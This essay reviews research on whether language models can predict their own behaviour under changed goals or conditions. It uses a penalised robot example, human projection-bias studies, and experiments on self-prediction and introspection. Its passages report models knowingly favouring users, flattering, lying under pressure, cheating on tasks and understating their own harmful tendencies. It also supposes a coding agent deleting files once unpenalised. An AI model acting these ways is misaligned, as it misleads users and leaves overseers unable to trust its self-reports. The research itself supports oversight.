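A robot with the same bias would carry part of its penalty into its prediction. Suppose it asks what it would do with λ = 0 but keeps half its present penalty for damage. It then calculates with λ = 0.5, which makes the path worth 7 − 0.5 = 6.5 and the shortcut 10 − 4 = 6. It predicts that it would take the path, but with λ = 0 it would take the shortcut.

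Read and van Leeuwen also found that people chose unhealthy snacks far more often on the spot than they had a week earlier. This is weaker evidence of bad prediction, because someone may order an apple for next week while knowing that they will want a Mars bar when the time comes. Read and van Leeuwen explain the reversal by the extra weight people give to immediate pleasure. In their illustration, a healthy option gives 25 units of pleasure at once and 200 later, an unhealthy one gives 100 at each time, and the person always counts delayed pleasure at half its value. On the spot, the unhealthy option is worth 150 and the healthy one 125. In advance, when all the pleasure is delayed, the healthy option is worth 112.5 and the unhealthy one 100.

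Other drives produce similar errors. Read and van Leeuwen describe an experiment by George Loewenstein and colleagues in which people chose between a chocolate bar and the answers to a quiz. Those who chose before trying the quiz were much more likely to take the chocolate than those who were already curious about the answers. *fMRI evidence of a hot-cold empathy gap* cites a study in which smokers who felt no craving underestimated how much they would value a cigarette when they craved one. It also cites similar findings about thirst and heroin addiction.

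In the snack experiment, people who chose in the late afternoon may have differed from those who chose after lunch in more than their appetite. de-Magistris and Gracia (2016), in *Assessing Projection Bias in Consumers’ Food Preferences*, therefore held all their sessions at the same time, before lunch. Their 89 participants bid real money for cheese that would arrive the next day, either at 1 p.m., when they expected to be hungry, or at 3 p.m., when they expected to be full. After three rounds, the researchers fed them until they were full and held three more. People bid more when they were hungry, whichever delivery time they had.

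This supports the earlier finding with a different product and a different measure, though it doesn't repeat the original experiment. Everyone bid hungry first and full second, so part of the fall in bids could come from the order of the rounds. But average bids had not changed significantly between the second and third rounds, before the meal. Hunger at the time of bidding should not have mattered at all, and even hunger at the time of delivery need not matter much, because the cheese keeps well and a buyer could save it for the evening.

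Hunger is fairly close to a change of goal, since it changes how much a person values food. People have an easier task than the robot in that they have been hungry and full thousands of times, while the robot may never have been without its penalty. But they can't run their own decision-making on a different appetite, which makes their task harder than that of a robot with a separate goal, which can run A(R).

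### Asking a copy that doesn't know

Researchers can check a language model's prediction of what it would do under other conditions by running a fresh copy under those conditions. Christian and Mazor did this for decisions made without knowing a person's race or gender. They tested GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B on 65 cases in which "yes" always favoured the person. Each case had eight versions, one for each combination of two genders and four races, and a ninth that mentioned neither and called the person "they". The table shows how far the models' answers were from their answers to the ninth version, measured in log odds of "yes".

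| Instruction to the model | Qwen2.5-7B: average distance from its blind decision | GPT-4.1: average distance from its blind decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Consider only a rewritten case without them, placed after the original | 3.81 | 7.25 |
| Estimate what you would have decided without knowing them | 5.46 | 9.24 |

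Every instruction moved the answers further from the blind decisions, and asking directly for the counterfactual moved them furthest. But the instructions partly reduced the average differences between groups, so someone who checked only those differences might have thought the instructions worked. In a scholarship case, GPT-4.1 at first favoured men by 0.67, but it favoured women by 1.95 when it tried to estimate its blind decision.

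The logarithmic scale makes some of these errors look more serious than they are. For instance, a move from 5 to 9 raises the probability of "yes" only from 99.3% to 99.99%. The averages therefore don't show how many decisions would have changed.

Christian and Mazor then gave the models a tool for sending a prompt to a fresh copy of themselves. When asked to estimate their blind decisions, GPT-4.1 used the tool 35% of the time and Qwen used it 8%. The prompts they wrote were often flawed. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender, but 18% of its prompts revealed the gender through a pronoun. Some prompts left out the question, as if the copy had read the conversation. The researchers therefore gave the models answers from copies that had received correctly edited prompts. Both models usually adopted these answers, which brought their decisions closer to the blind ones than they had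 been with any instruction or with none.

In a second experiment, the models did not always follow the copy. They judged disputes between the user and someone else, and were given the verdict of a copy that didn't know which side was the user's. GPT-4.1 adopted the copy's verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% of the time when it didn't. Christian and Mazor infer that the models sometimes favour users knowingly. An agent can evidently be given the answer to a hypothetical question and still not act on it.

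These experiments change only the model's information, not its goal. But querying a copy would work just as well for a goal that comes from the prompt, because one can rewrite that part of the prompt, but not for a goal that comes from training.

### How small a change would be enough?

An operator may want to know how much weight the robot could put on damage and still cross the flower bed. The answer is just under 3/7. Language models do badly on a similar question about their inputs. In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had seven models make yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a person of a certain age and education earned more than $50,000. They then asked each model to change the details so that its prediction would flip, and tested the changed version on a fresh copy of the model.

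On the income task, 97% of the alterations worked when Mayne and colleagues didn't ask for a small change, but only 36% worked when they asked for the smallest alteration that would. No model found the smallest one in more than 32% of cases on any of the three tasks. When models weren't asked for a small change, they often made extreme ones. To turn a cheap house into one worth over $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 chose the largest house available, with the most rooms and floors, 46% of the time.

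Mayne and colleagues reworded the income question in 50 ways for one model, and 91% of its failed alterations failed under every wording, so unstable predictions don't explain the failures. A model that fails this way might tell the operator that the robot would take the shortcut with λ = 0, which is true but unhelpful, or with λ = 0.9, which is false.

### Descriptions that fit any assistant

Blandfort and Pawar asked models about tendencies instead of single decisions. They used nine sets of tests on behaviors such as flattery, lying under pressure and cheating on tasks. For example, in one set they measured how often a model gave up a correct answer in each school or university subject when a user objected. The model had to predict these rates. A correlation of 1 between predicted and measured rates would mean they rose and fell exactly together, and 0 would mean the predictions did not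 track the measured rates.

| Source of the prediction | Information given | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The model, asked about itself | A description | 0.04 |
| The model, asked about AI agents in general | A description | 0.16 |
| The model, asked about itself | Its own record in other conditions | 0.19 |
| A separate model acting as analyst | The same record | 0.28 |
| The model, asked about itself | The exact test items | 0.24 |
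| The model, asked about AI agents in general | The exact test items | 0.28 |
| Other models, asked about themselves | The exact test items | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | None from the model itself | 0.53 |

The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is within the margin of error. Averaging what other models did was a much better guide than any of the models' answers.

On some tests, little of the variation was specific to the individual model. For example, models mostly find the same academic subjects hard. But in tests of whether agents follow a company's policies, up to 97% of the reliable variation was specific to the model. Even there, self-predictions made with the test items reached only 0.11 and 0.22, partly because the models saw only the start of a long interaction.

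Models also predicted their own behavior too favorably. When working from a description, they put their own rates an average of 15 percentage points below those of AI agents in general in cases where a high rate would be harmful. Larger models were not clearly more accurate. An operator who asks what a penalty is preventing is asking about harmful conduct, so a model's answer will probably be too reassuring.

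These tests change the situation but not the model's goal. A model that can't say what it would do under its own goal might still be able to say what it would do under another, because a clearly stated goal gives it more to reason from than a bare description of a test. For example, someone who knows that an agent will maximise R, and how much R each route yields, can predict its route without knowing anything else about it.

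### Training models to predict themselves

Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of their own behaviour. On new categories of question, the correlation between Llama 3.3 70B's predictions and its behaviour rose from 0.46 to above 0.7, whether the behaviour was measured before or after the training. But the training also changed the models' behaviour, Llama's most of all, so Llama's predictions partly described how it behaved before the training.

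The models also learned a narrow skill. Training Llama to predict features of its next reply, such as the second word, raised its accuracy on new kinds of feature from 46% to 74%. It hardly improved at predicting its general tendencies, where the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.19. Predicting one's reply to a particular prompt seems to be a different skill from predicting how one usually behaves.

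Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that a model's reports about itself can track changes in its behaviour. They trained Qwen3-8B to report whether removing part of a prompt, such as a hint about the right answer, would change its response. The training examples described the original model, but the model's behaviour drifted somewhat during training, despite a penalty meant to limit this. When the old and new behaviour called for different reports, the model's report matched its new behaviour 79% of the time on questions with hints, 82% on moral judgements and 63% on refusals. Without the penalty, its reports fitted the original model better.

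This is compatible with Blandfort and Pawar's result. Guo and colleagues asked about one prompt at a time, while a general tendency involves many prompts. Their penalty on drift also kept the training examples nearly true. When they varied the share of examples that matched the model's current behaviour, the effect appeared only when about 70% or more matched.

They also combined this training with other material, including warm conversations that make models more inclined to flatter. The model's behaviour shifted, and so did its reports, although no example described the new behaviour. This is close to changing a model's goal through training. But the model was describing itself after the change, and the researchers did not ask it to forecast what the extra training would do.

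#### Do the gains transfer?

Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, tested nine kinds of question about a model's own behaviour. Even strong models made simple mistakes. GPT-5.5 predicted that a misleading sentence would not change its answer to an arithmetic problem, but in nine of ten trials the sentence changed it from 623 to 622. Rewarding smaller models for correct predictions raised average scores in all three model families trained. Training on one kind of question often helped with others, but unevenly. Training on long conversations with simulated users improved two of the models on the main test and made the third worse.

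In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) report wider transfer. They built a system that looks for surprising behaviour in ordinary conversations, edits the prompt, and measures whether the behaviour changes. In one case, a model whose instructions included a rule to reply with "NO other text" invented a file name. Without that rule, it pointed out that the file was missing. Removing such a rule is much like removing a term from a goal, so of these studies, this one includes the changes closest to deleting the robot's penalty.

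Karvonen and colleagues trained two Qwen models to predict whether such edits would change their own behaviour. Both improved substantially, including on conversations from a source not used in training and on questions with planted hints. They did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which predicted the Qwen models' behaviour from the same conversations. But the scores combine many kinds of edit, so they don't show how well the models predict the effect of removing an instruction.

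### The dispute over privileged access

If an outside model does as well, the trained model may have learned general facts about how language models behave, without using special knowledge of itself, which researchers call privileged access. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) define introspection as requiring such access. A system introspects, on their definition, only if it learns about its internal states more reliably than an outsider could with equal or less computation. A patient who reads a thermometer learns their own temperature, but not by introspection, because anyone else could read it too. For the same reason, a model that queries a copy of itself isn't introspecting.

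Song and colleagues tested this with temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are. Four models each wrote a sentence and then judged whether their temperature was high or low. They nearly always answered "high" after a request for a crazy sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the real setting. They judged their own temperature no better than other models did when given the same sentence.

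*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav et al., 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. Models had to predict, for example, a particular word in their next reply, or what they would choose in an ethical dilemma after long reasoning. On average, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021). In the dilemmas, GPT-5.2's predictions were also closer to its choices after reasoning than its immediate answers were, so it wasn't just reporting its first reaction.

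Both findings have other possible explanations. The other models had not been trained on the behaviour of the model they were predicting, and training them on it first would make the comparison fairer. Asking the model to predict a considered choice may also have made it consider the dilemma more carefully. Naphade and colleagues' analysis of another model gives some support for this. That model spread its attention more evenly over the text when it predicted its choice, which they suggest led to a broader analysis of the problem.

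In a fairer comparison, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on data about themselves and about each other. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. Zeng and colleagues found an advantage for self-prediction in one pair of models but not in another. Song and colleagues cite an influential early test, published by Felix Binder and colleagues in 2024, as evidence for privileged access, while Karvonen and colleagues say that it found none.

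Guo and colleagues offer the most direct evidence in favour. They copied internal activity from one run of their trained model into another run. When this changed the model's answer, the model's report about its answer tended to change in the same direction (correlation 0.89). The report therefore seems to draw on the processing that produces the answer. In a model trained without the penalty on drift, the correlation was 0.53.

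Privileged access would help little with a question about another goal. While the robot plans with the penalty, the activity in its network helps work out what to do under U, and may contain little information about what the robot would do under R. A robot that can run A(R) doesn't need privileged access to answer that question.

### Assigning the other goal

None of the studies described here tests a model's prediction of what it would do under a different assigned goal by then giving it that goal. Such a test would be straightforward for goals that come from a prompt. Researchers could tell a model to maximise R − P, ask what it would do if told to maximise R instead, and then give a fresh copy that instruction and see what it did.

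Researchers should also ask the same question of a copy with no assigned goal. If the copy with the penalty wrongly predicted "path" more often than this copy did, its present goal would be distorting its prediction, as present hunger distorted people's choices of snacks. Having a different model predict the first model's choices would show whether the first model's knowledge of itself gave it any advantage. The tasks would have to be harder than the garden, where a capable model could just pick the largest number in the R column. For example, a coding agent might predict which shortcuts it would take in a long project if it no longer lost points for deleting files.

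If the goal came from training, the researchers would have to train copies of the model with the other reward. They would need several, because retrained copies can differ by chance, and they should ask the model what percentage of copies would take the shortcut. If seven of ten did, 70% would be a good forecast.
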